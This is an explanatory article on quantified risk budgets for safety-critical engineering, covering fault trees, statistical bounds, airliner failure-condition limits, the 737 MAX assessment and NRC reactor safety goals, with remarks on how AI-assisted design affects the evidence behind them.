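# Risk budgets and quantified safety guarantees for engineering systems designed with AI assistance

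## What a risk budget is and where AI enters the design

A risk budget limits how often an engineered system may cause a stated harm and divides that limit among the possible causes. Engineers write risk budgets for systems whose failures can kill people, such as nuclear reactors, cars and airliners. For airliners, the limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Once engineers divide the limit, the hydraulics team knows how much of the total it may use, and a regulator can ask each team for evidence that it is within its share.

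AI-assisted design is engineering in which AI proposes designs, writes code or proofs, or drafts safety analysis, whether or not the finished system contains AI. The risk limit does not depend on who did the work. A pump allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands has the same limit whether a person or an AI designed it. But the evidence that the pump meets the limit does depend on who did the work, because engineers usually support a failure figure with the record of similar parts and the process that people followed in designing them. Tan (2026) observes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that AI changes who or what produces a piece of engineering work but does not change the need for evidence.

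### Hazard, risk and safety case

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. A car with no pressure in its brake lines is in a hazardous state even when parked in a garage, but harm follows only if somebody drives it and needs to stop. The risk a hazard poses depends on how probable and how severe the harm is. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complains that writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably. Safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk because a designer can lower a risk by making the harm either less likely or less severe.

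The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context, and a safe system as one whose risk is below that level. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft can differ between commercial and military service. The total risk allowed in a budget therefore can't be found by calculation. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to agree on it, and they can set it too loosely, which leads to deaths, or too strictly, which holds up useful inventions.

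The limit must also specify which harm it covers. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, warns that an expected value (probability times consequence) is not enough for a cautious decision maker, who gives the extremes more weight than the average. A probabilistic risk assessment shows the extremes by calculating how often accidents of each severity will occur. Analysts build it from failure data, fault trees and event trees. An event tree traces what happens after an initial fault, depending on whether each safeguard works or fails.

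A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its usual parts: claims, which are true-or-false statements about the system; evidence, such as test results; and arguments that connect the two. A risk budget supplies many of the claims, such as "The cooling system fails to start at most once in 10,000 demands", which the safety case must then justify.

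### Targets, estimates and bounds

In an engineering document, the figure "1 in 1,000" can be a target, an estimate or a bound. A target is a value that somebody has decided the part must meet. An estimate is the analyst's best reading of the record. For example, if a type of pump failed 12 times in 12,000 starts, its estimated probability of failure on demand (the chance that a protective function does not work when the system needs it) is 1 in 1,000. A bound is an upper limit that the data support at a stated confidence level. At 95% confidence, the pump's record supports a bound of only about 1.6 in 1,000, because a somewhat less reliable pump could have produced the same record by luck.

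A test with no failures shows the difference between an estimate and a bound. Dividing failures by trials gives an estimated failure probability of zero, which should not go into a risk budget. To find a bound, suppose a part fails with probability p on each independent trial. It then survives n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 in 1,000, that probability drops below 5% when n reaches 2,995. A tester who sees no failures in 2,995 trials can therefore state, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. Tan gives the same figure, and 299 trials for a bound of 1 in 100. As a rule of thumb, the 95% bound is about 3 divided by n.

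The 95% describes the test procedure, which parts worse than the bound would pass less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular part has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

Mistaking a target for a measurement undermines a risk calculation. Suppose a supplier receives a target of 1 in 1,000 and prints it on a datasheet. An analyst at another company then copies the figure into a calculation as though someone had measured it. Even if the arithmetic is correct, the result still rests on a target that nobody has shown was met.

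### Dividing the limit with a fault tree

Allocation divides a system-level limit into limits for functions, components or failure causes. The usual tool is a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event into combinations of causes joined by OR and AND, so that an analyst can calculate the event's probability. The method came out of American aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that a handbook issued by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1981 became the leading reference in every field that used fault trees.

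OR means that either cause alone is enough. The exact rule is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). *Probability Tools and Techniques* (2009), a nuclear engineering course text, explains that the last term is subtracted because simple addition double-counts the cases in which both causes occur. Safety analysts often skip the subtraction. For rare causes the overlap is tiny (two independent causes at 1 in 1,000 coincide once in a million), and ignoring it can only make the answer too high. The sum is therefore an upper bound however the causes are related, and risk budgets depend on this bound. If the parts' shares add up to no more than the system's limit, and every part stays within its share, the system stays within its limit.

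That holds only if the tree contains all the causes. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for tracking the risk of AI systems while they run, divides a total risk budget among datasets, hardware and models. It cautions that checking only the total is weaker than checking each share, because unused budget in one component can offset an excess in another. It also cautions that if the true risk is larger than the sum of the components' risks, the difference must fit within the limit too.

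AND means that the causes must occur together, which has probability P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). This equals P(A) × P(B) only when the causes are independent, meaning that A occurring does not change the probability of B.

Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails to start once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million demands. But suppose 5% of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood in the pump room or a mechanic who reassembled both in the same wrong way. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts. It disables both pumps in 5% of 1/1,000 of demands, or 50 in a million. The remaining failures coincide in (0.95/1,000)² of demands, or about 0.9 in a million. In total, both pumps fail in about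 51 in a million demands, roughly fifty times as often as independent pumps would.

| Number of pumps | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if 5% of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 5.1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 5.0 in 100,000 |

Adding a third pump barely reduces the risk, although it would reduce it a thousandfold if the pumps failed independently. If the budget allowed the pair to fail once in 100,000 demands, the designer would have to bring shared causes down to about 0.9% of failures, perhaps with separate rooms, separate power supplies and different manufacturers. Without any evidence about shared causes, the designer can safely assume only that two pumps are as reliable as one. Paté-Cornell notes that redundant parts help only to the extent that they fail independently, and that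 floods, storms and earthquakes affect all of them at once.

### Random failure and design error

The pump example assumed that someone had counted failures, which is usually true for hardware that wears out. Khlaaf explains that hardware analysis relies on knowing what each part should do and having measured its mean time between failures. Individual copies of a part fail at different times, but a large enough collection shows a steady failure rate. For parts with no failure record of their own, Paté-Cornell lists substitutes, including data on similar parts, tests, engineering models and expert opinion. The designers of the first nuclear power plants, for instance, drew on the US Navy's experience with submarine reactors.

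A design error is present in every copy of a system and causes the same failure in each copy that meets the triggering conditions. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. Only a change to the design removes the error, so repairing a copy or replacing it with a new one does not help. If the controllers of both pumps run the same flawed program and meet the same conditions, P(B given A) is close to 1 and the second pump gives almost no protection against that failure.

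People disagree about whether such an error can have a probability. Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety as if failures were random is technically infeasible and does not help anyone find the flaw. Paté-Cornell's method does allow a probability. It distinguishes the randomness of a fair die from ignorance about whether the die is fair, and uses Bayesian probability, a degree of belief based on all available evidence, for both. Tan declines to use subjective probabilities to give a one-off decision a statistical guarantee. These positions are partly compatible. An expert's degree of belief that a program contains a fatal flaw can be a sensible estimate, and a manager may use it to decide where to spend money on testing. But it cannot serve as a statistical bound, because it is not based on repeated trials.

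Where engineers cannot measure the probability of design errors, industry mostly relies on development assurance, which is required planning, review and testing meant to find those errors. The required rigour increases with the consequences of failure. The National Academies describe a scale of safety integrity levels from SIL 1, for systems such as traffic lights at a junction, to SIL 4, for fly-by-wire flight controls. Higher levels involve more redundancy, more testing and stricter design rules. A risk budget therefore often lists failure rates for hardware but a level of effort for design errors.

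### What a bound and a proof each assert

A probabilistic bound is an upper limit on a failure probability, valid under stated assumptions and, if it is statistical, at a stated confidence. It applies to a population, such as all the demands on one type of pump or all the outputs of one version of an AI model on one kind of task, so any single case may still fail. Tan gives the conditions for a statistical bound on AI output: the trials must represent the population in which the output will be used, the people or tools that judge each trial must be reliable, and the model must stay the same, so a new version needs new trials. The main advantage of a bound is that it can cover causes nobody understands, since one can count failures without explaining them. The drawback is that a limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many trials.

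A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The proof covers every case within the model, so it needs no sample and has no confidence level. Tan distinguishes two of the weak points, which lie outside the proof. The checker may contain a bug, which a further proof can sometimes rule out. The specification may also miss part of what people wanted, which no proof can generally rule out when the requirement is in ordinary language. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to be true of the real system, including the specification, the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware. In the British Safeguarded AI programme, which seeks guarantees relative to a model of the world, the trusted base also includes that model. In a risk budget, a proof can bring the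 entry for violations of the specification close to zero, but it does not change the entries for a wrong specification or broken hardware.

### Where AI enters, and which lines it affects

AI can propose the design. In a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, undergraduates had four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine with AI copilots. *Can AI build a jet engine?* (MIT News, 2026) quotes Zolti Spakovszky, director of the university's Gas Turbine Laboratory, as concluding that AI can substantially speed up safety-critical hardware work but that engineering judgement "remains the decisive differentiator". A design proposal determines the structure of the fault tree, such as how many pumps there are, whether they share a power supply and how much margin a casting has. It affects the budget's hardware lines and especially its common-cause lines. Existing failure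 data remain useful where the AI picks standard parts but are much less useful where it invents new ones.

The same AI agent can both propose a design and write the code for it. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report that an agent turned a 219-word requirements document into a complete processor layout, ready for manufacture, in 12 hours. The agent wrote both the circuit description and the testbench, the program that exercises the circuit and checks its answers. If the agent misread the requirements and carried the same error into both, the tests would pass and the chip would be wrong. This is the same problem as in the pump example, with the design and its check in place of the two pumps.

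In Tan's own case study, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generates the geometry of an aluminium wing-spar segment. It had no access to the checker, and the result passed all 23 checks at the first attempt, but those checks covered only geometry and file validity. Conventional software then computed the stresses. As the calculation grid became finer, the peak stress in one region rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a change of 25.9% relative to the higher value, against a tolerance of 5%. Both values are well below the metal's yield strength of 469 megapascals, but Tan withheld the pass because the criterion required a settled value. The acceptance criteria accounted for a misleading peak at the root of the spar but not for the one at the tip. They began as an AI-assisted draft, which Tan approved before any result existed.

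Errors in code and gaps in the specification both count towards the design-error line of the risk budget. AI-written proofs reduce the risk on that line, because a sound checker accepts only valid proofs, whoever wrote them. The remaining doubt is about the specification and the rest of the trusted base.

When AI drafts the hazard analysis, it also affects which lines the budget has and how strict they are. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on cases from real car projects, in which engineers grade each hazard from A to D, the strictest, or below A if it needs no special integrity level. The models often described hazards plausibly but graded them poorly. The best model, GPT-5.5, since superseded, scored 0.261 on a measure that averages over the grades and on which 1 is perfect. Of the hazards that experts had graded A to C, the models put 14.9% below A when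 the prompt included a few worked examples, and 41.0% when it told them to write out their reasoning first. In one case a model underrated a driver's chance of avoiding a person in the road and moved the hazard from B to D, which errs on the safe side but wastes effort. Undergrading a hazard is worse, and if the analysis misses a hazard altogether, the budget has no line for it and nobody can see an overrun. The software around the model also has hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies a hazard-analysis method to such a tool and finds model calls that nobody logs and reports that go out with unresolved validation errors.

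When an AI model is a component of the product, it needs its own line in the risk budget. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) analyzes an emergency braking system that relies on neural networks. It divides a total failure limit among several failure modes, weighting each by how often the car meets the conditions for it. A neural network's failures resemble both random failures and design errors. Engineers can measure its error rate, much as they would measure a pump's failure rate. But its training examples are in effect its specification, and as the National Academies point out, no set of examples covers every input, and error rates climb when rare situations become common. Every car with the same network has the same blind spots, so an error rate measured in clear daylight does not limit how high the error rate could be in fog.

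## Airliners: one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

The limit of one in a billion flight hours applies separately to each way an airliner's systems can fail catastrophically, not to the aircraft as a whole. Regulators call each of these a failure condition. Examples can include losing all electrical power and a tail surface moving to the end of its range without a command. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is better known as AC 25.1309-1B. It contains a history of the limit and a method for showing that a design meets it. Manufacturers may propose other methods.

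### Where one in a billion came from

British regulators derived the figure from their work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. They reasoned that Concorde should have less than one such accident in 10 million hours, and the Concorde standard applied that limit to all catastrophic failure conditions combined.

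To check the total, somebody had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, which the regulators found impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ accidents per hour × 10% ÷ 100 conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

The FAA adopted the British approach in *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), explaining that aircraft systems had become so complex that engineers could not always judge the effects of a failure from conventional analysis, tests and past experience.

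The accident rate and the 10% were rough estimates, and the figure of 100 catastrophic conditions had even less support. Sassofia (2024), a training firm, reproduces European guidance in which regulators describe that figure as "assumed, arbitrarily". The limit on each condition keeps the total within the target only if the assumption holds. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at its limit, every condition would pass but the total would be three times the target. The FAA also accepts that a calculated value up to three times the limit can count as "on the order of" one in a billion. With 300 conditions at three in a billion each, the total would be 9 in 10 million, almost the whole accident rate from which the British started. The count also depends on how finely the analyst divides the failures, since splitting one broad condition into two doubles its allowance.

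Equal shares also ignore cost. Suppose that keeping a condition below probability p costs c/p, and that c is 100 times larger for flight controls than for cabin pressure. The cheapest way to divide a fixed total probability between them is in proportion to the square root of c, which gives flight controls ten times the share of cabin pressure and costs 40% less than equal shares. But equal shares need no negotiation. A team designing the hydraulics knows its limit on the first day, and a regulator can assess the team's work without waiting for the electrical team to finish.

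If a type of airliner flies 100 million hours in total, a failure condition at the one-in-a-billion limit would occur 0.1 times on average. This fits the FAA's definition of "extremely improbable", a condition that nobody expects to occur in the life of all aircraft of that type. But a hundred such conditions would together cause ten accidents on average. The FAA states that its values are not accident-rate goals or expectations. It has kept them because aircraft designed under its guidance have had an acceptable safety record. That record is good evidence for the whole approach, including redundancy and engineering judgement, but it is little help in deciding whether one in a billion was a better choice than one in 100 million.

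### Severity classes and average probability

A manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list how each function could fail and put each failure condition into one of five classes. The class determines the limit on how often that failure condition may occur.

| Class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
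| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

From minor upwards, each step up in severity class lowers the allowed probability of failure by a factor of 100. But the FAA describes classification as necessarily qualitative, so the largest adjustment in the budget depends on judgement.

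The average probability per flight hour is the number of times engineers predict the condition will occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice, analysts calculate the probability for a typical flight and divide it by the flight's length. For conditions that arise only in one phase, such as landing, the limit applies to each flight instead, because dividing by the length of a ten-hour flight would make a landing failure look ten times rarer than it is.

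Some failures matter only in certain circumstances, and the FAA lists probabilities for those circumstances that analysts may use without further justification. For a flight condition that requires a stall warning, the list gives both 1 in 100 flights, from in-service observation, and 4 in a million flights, from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Analysts multiply the failure rate of the stall warning system by one of these values, so their choice can change the result by a factor of 2,500.

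The budget also excludes some potentially fatal hazards. Separate rules cover the main structure, as well as engine rotors that burst through their casing. The FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for evacuation equipment, because an evacuation depends on too many factors for anyone to determine its probability.

### Single failures and hidden failures

No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, whatever its probability. A designer who calculates that a valve will jam once in a trillion hours must still show that the aircraft would survive the jam. The rule protects passengers when the calculation is wrong, which matters because nobody can check a figure like one in a trillion against experience.

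The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If the same flood could disable two pumps, for example, losing both counts as a single failure. The rule has a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree simply would not happen. The FAA does not let manufacturers use probabilities to argue for that exception.

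The FAA has separate rules for hidden failures, which it calls latent. If a backup fails without a warning, the aircraft may fly for months with no protection. The chance that the backup has already failed is roughly its failure rate multiplied by its exposure time, the interval between checks. Designers must first try to eliminate such failures, for example by adding a monitor that alerts the crew. For those that remain, they can either limit the product of rate and exposure time to 1 in 1,000 or show that the failure cannot stay hidden for more than one flight. A further limit applies if two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one can stay hidden for more than one flight. Once the hidden failure is present, the remaining failures that could complete the catastrophe must together occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours. These limits are needed because an aircraft's average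 risk can be low even if, on some flights, a single likely failure would cause a catastrophe.

### A small fault tree

In an invented design, a computer can move an aircraft's tail surface, and an uncommanded movement to the limit would be catastrophic. That movement can happen if either the computer issues a wrong command when the monitor that should disconnect it has already failed unnoticed, or both sensors that feed the computer fail on the same flight. If only one sensor fails, the computer detects the disagreement and switches the function off. A flight lasts 2.5 hours.

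| Event | Failures per hour | Exposure time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer issues a wrong command | 1 in 1 million | 2.5 hours | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Monitor has failed unnoticed | 1 in 1 million | 500 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| First sensor fails | 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 hours | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Second sensor fails | 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 hours | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

AND joins the computer and monitor, so their probabilities multiply to 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. The two sensors' probabilities multiply to 0.625 × 10⁻⁹. OR joins the two branches, so their probabilities add up to 1.875 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Dividing by 2.5 hours gives 0.75 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is within the limit. The monitor also meets its own limit, since 5 × 10⁻⁴ is 1 in 2,000.

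If an airline then checks the monitor every 1,500 hours instead of every 500, the total rises to 1.75 in a billion. That might still pass as "on the order of" one in a billion, but the monitor now has a 1.5 in 1,000 chance of having failed unnoticed, which exceeds the limit on hidden failures. A shared cause raises the risk much more. If 1% of sensor failures come from ice that blocks both sensors, both fail once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the limit. The ice would also count as a single failure, so the design would be unacceptable even if ice were far rarer.

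The FAA works through a similar example with seven combinations of failures. Their probabilities add up to about 0.89 in a billion per flight hour, which is within the limit, but the design still does not pass, for two reasons. In one combination, the hidden failure has a probability of 4 in 1,000. In another, once the hidden failure has happened, the failure that would complete the catastrophe occurs twice in 100,000 hours.

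### Why design errors have no number

The invented tree includes hardware failures in the computer but leaves out mistakes in its program. The FAA defines an error as a mistake by the crew, maintenance staff or developers, including one in the requirements, design or implementation. Errors may cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures. Engineers cannot give an error a probability before they find it, because they do not know how often the conditions that trigger it will arise. They cannot get the number by testing either, because they would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure to support a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

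Engineers can sometimes test every state of a simple system, but for a complex one they use development assurance. The industry standards for this process are ARP4754 for aircraft and systems, and DO-178C for software. Both use levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure would not affect safety. At every level from D up to A, developers must test the software against its requirements. From level C up, the tests must also execute every statement in the program. From level B up, they must exercise every outcome of every decision. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome, and independent reviewers must check more of the work.

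Level A software might contain no dangerous errors or several, and nobody can convert the label into a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours. The example's result of 0.75 in a billion therefore assumes that the design is correct. If the sum leaves out the software, a reader may take the missing number for zero. Inserting an invented number would be worse, because it would make the total look complete.

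The FAA tries to prevent both mistakes by using numbers to supplement engineering judgement. In its view, a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a condition is extremely improbable. Even a result below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

Code written by AI needs no new probability under this system, because the assurance level depends on the severity of a failure, not on who wrote the code. But DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool when it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Developers can therefore use an unqualified AI to draft code that people fully verify, but they must qualify an AI that reviews code in place of a person.

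### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused an automatic function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly by adjusting the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines tended to raise the nose when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS activated again five seconds later.

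In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that Boeing classified an uncommanded MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". This classification set a limit of about 1 in 100,000 flight hours, ten thousand times looser than the limit for a catastrophic condition. It also exempted MCAS from the single-failure rule, so Boeing could let the function depend on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. If, hypothetically, such a sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in 100,000 hours, the design meets its target. But if the same condition is catastrophic, the sensor fails ten thousand times too often, and the single-failure rule would forbid the design even if the sensor were reliable enough.

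Boeing based the classification on the assumptions that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, immediately trim away the extra force on the controls, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The NTSB found these assumptions consistent with FAA guidance. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabilizer movement but not the faulty sensor that might cause it. A false angle of attack also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and triggered alerts about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes. The pilots on both accident flights therefore faced several problems at once, rather than the single problem simulated in the tests.

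The Lion Air pilots took far longer to respond than the design analysis had assumed. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) found that the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors differed by about 21 degrees on its last two flights. According to ThePrint's account of the Indonesian investigators' findings, the design analysis allowed pilots one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. The crew on the flight before the accident took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS, even with a third pilot in the cockpit. The next day's crew faced more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in six minutes and never identified the cause. The Ethiopian crew apparently did use the cutoff switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. According to the NTSB, the data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutoff position shortly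 before the crash, and MCAS then activated again.

Accounts differ on how much stabilizer movement Boeing considered. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) describes a finding that Boeing assessed only three seconds of MCAS activation, or 0.81 degrees of movement, and did not consider repeated activations. The NTSB reports that the hazard assessment included movement up to the maximum MCAS could command, which pilots evaluated in a simulator. Both can be true if Boeing simulated the full movement but assumed in its failure analysis that pilots would intervene after three seconds. Boeing had raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees during development, according to AirInsight's account of the Indonesian findings, so three seconds covered about a third of one activation.

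The sensor was faulty because a repair shop had miscalibrated it, according to the findings listed by World of Aviation, so this was not a random failure either. An alert that should have shown that the sensors disagreed did not work on this aircraft because of a development mistake. After the earlier flight, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts but not the shaking control column or the runaway stabilizer, and the aircraft took off again the next morning. A calculation based only on how often sensors break would not have included any of these errors.

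The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots, and recommended that the FAA develop better methods for testing assumptions about crews. In a 2024 circular, the FAA asks manufacturers to verify that pilots will recognise each warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. Manufacturers must also consider what happens if pilots act late or not at all. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, an analyst may treat the crew's response as successful. This effectively gives the pilots a failure probability of zero in a fault tree, supported by judgement and simulator tests.

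An AI that drafts a hazard assessment could also grade a hazard too low, as the language models that Wu and colleagues tested on car hazards often did. In aviation, a hazard graded too low receives a looser limit, a shallower analysis and possibly an exemption from the single-failure rule, so later calculations may not expose the error.

### The standard for machine learning

Under DO-178C, developers write requirements and then trace the code back to them. That works poorly for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives perception in poor visibility and prediction of flight paths as aviation tasks for which machine learning is attractive. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for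 such functions, ARP6983/ED-324.

EUROCAE opened a draft of the standard for public comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an SAE International and EUROCAE presentation from that month, lists June 2026 as the committee's planned publication date. Neither document establishes whether the committee met that date or whether the standard gives learned functions a failure rate. EUROCAE's title for the draft begins with "Process Standard", which suggests a development assurance approach like that of DO-178C. A failure rate could still enter through the safety assessment. In EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025), committee members from Boeing and Collins Aerospace discuss how the standard connects with ARP4761A, which describes safety assessment methods such as fault tree analysis.

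A learned function does not fit the FAA's division between errors and failures, because its mistakes resemble design errors but have a measurable rate. If a network misreads the runway once in 10,000 approaches, a fault tree without that figure omits a known cause of accidents. An analyst who includes the figure can validly multiply it by the failure rate of a backup camera only if the same conditions, such as low sun, do not make both fail. Some networks are easier to check because they imitate a reference that engineers can inspect, as in versions of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. For networks that learn by trial and error, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a separate report on the gaps in ED-324, with a target date of June 2027.

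## Nuclear reactors: limits on core damage and the analysis behind them

A US nuclear reactor's risk budget starts from the risk to people who live nearby, whereas an airliner's starts from failures in the aircraft. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risks of accidental death and fatal cancer. From these goals, NRC staff derived limits on damage to the reactor's core, which holds the nuclear fuel, and on releases of radioactive material. To compare a plant with those limits, analysts work up from the failure rates of parts such as valves and generators to the frequency of an accident.

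### From the neighbours to the core

The goal for early death covers an average person within a mile of the plant, and the goal for fatal cancer covers people within 10 miles. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* gives the yearly limits that designers of advanced reactors use for these goals as 1 in 2 million for early death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer. Each limit is 0.1% of the existing risk, which implies existing yearly risks of about 1 in 2,000 for a fatal accident and 1 in 500 for fatal cancer. The commissioners chose 0.1% because they expected that people near a plant would then have no special concern about it. They added that a somewhat larger risk would not necessarily be significant.

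A neighbour's risk depends on the wind, the evacuation and other factors outside the plant, so the NRC uses two substitutes that are easier to calculate. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents with severe core damage per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Large early release frequency includes only accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby have evacuated.

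| What the limit covers | Highest frequency per reactor-year | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Cancer deaths |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 | Early deaths |

The two limits are consistent if the containment, the strong building around the reactor, fails early in at most one in ten core damage accidents. Meeting the release limit also meets the goal for early deaths if the average person living near the plant has at most a 1 in 20 chance of dying in such a release, since 1/100,000 × 1/20 is 1 in 2 million.

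The 1986 policy included an earlier limit, a guideline of 1 in a million per year for a "large release", but the NRC had not defined that term. When the staff tried to define it, they found that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and they gave up in 1993. A limit on one part of a system can therefore unintentionally change the total risk that society agreed to.

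The health goals also leave out some kinds of harm. The NRC has considered adding a goal for land contamination several times, most recently after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, but has not added one. More than 100,000 people left their homes after that accident, but nobody died of acute radiation sickness, so a similar accident would barely count towards the limit on early deaths.

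None of these numbers is a licensing requirement for existing plants. In 1990 the commissioners judged the calculations too uncertain for that purpose. The NRC presumes that a plant that complies with its detailed regulations is adequately safe, and it uses the goals mainly to judge whether those regulations are strict enough.

### One accident, step by step

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it needs cooling water for days or longer. Most cooling systems run on electricity, and according to the NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk*, plants keep emergency diesel generators for when the main supply fails. An event tree for a loss of power starts with the failure of the grid.

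Suppose a plant has two diesel generators, either of which can power the cooling system. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can cool the core for eight hours, until the batteries that power its controls run out. If that pump also fails, the crew has about one hour to restore power.

| Event | Frequency or probability |
|---|---|
| The grid connection fails | 1 in 25 per year |
| Both diesel generators fail | 1.36 in 1,000 |
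| The steam-driven pump fails | 1 in 20 |
| Power is still off after one hour | 1 in 2 |
| Power is still off after eight hours | 1 in 10 |

A fault tree gives the probability that both diesel generators fail. Each one fails to start on 0.5% of demands and breaks down while running on another 1.5%, for a total of 2%. If 5% of those failures have a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, the probability that both fail is 0.05 × 0.02 + (0.95 × 0.02)², or 0.00136. The plant then loses all its usual power sources 0.04 × 0.00136 times a year, or about 5.4 times every 100,000 years.

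From there the tree has two routes to core damage. Either the steam-driven pump fails and power stays off for an hour (1/20 × 1/2 = 0.025), or the pump works and power stays off for eight hours (19/20 × 1/10 = 0.095). Their combined probability is 0.12, so this accident damages the core about 6.5 times in a million reactor-years. If the containment fails early in one case in 20, the frequency of a large early release is about 3.3 in 10 million reactor-years.

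The loss of power accounts for 6.5% of the plant's core damage limit. In 1985 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts who advise the NRC, supported the principle that no single issue should account for more than about 10% of a safety objective. The invented plant meets that standard and has 93.5% of the limit left for pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes and all other causes.

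An analyst who treated the generators as independent would get 1.9 in a million, less than a third of the true figure. The tree above also has no branch for a flood, which would matter much more than contaminated fuel. A flood that cut the grid connection, swamped both generators and the pump, and kept repair crews away would use the plant's entire limit if it happened once in 10,000 years.

### Spending from the budget

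The operator of a licensed plant may want to make a change that slightly raises the chance of an accident, for instance to save money on maintenance. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, limits how much risk such a change may add.

| Added core damage per reactor-year | Added large early release per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
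|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers it even if nobody has calculated the plant's total |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Considers it only if the plant's total is within the limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1 million | Does not normally consider it |

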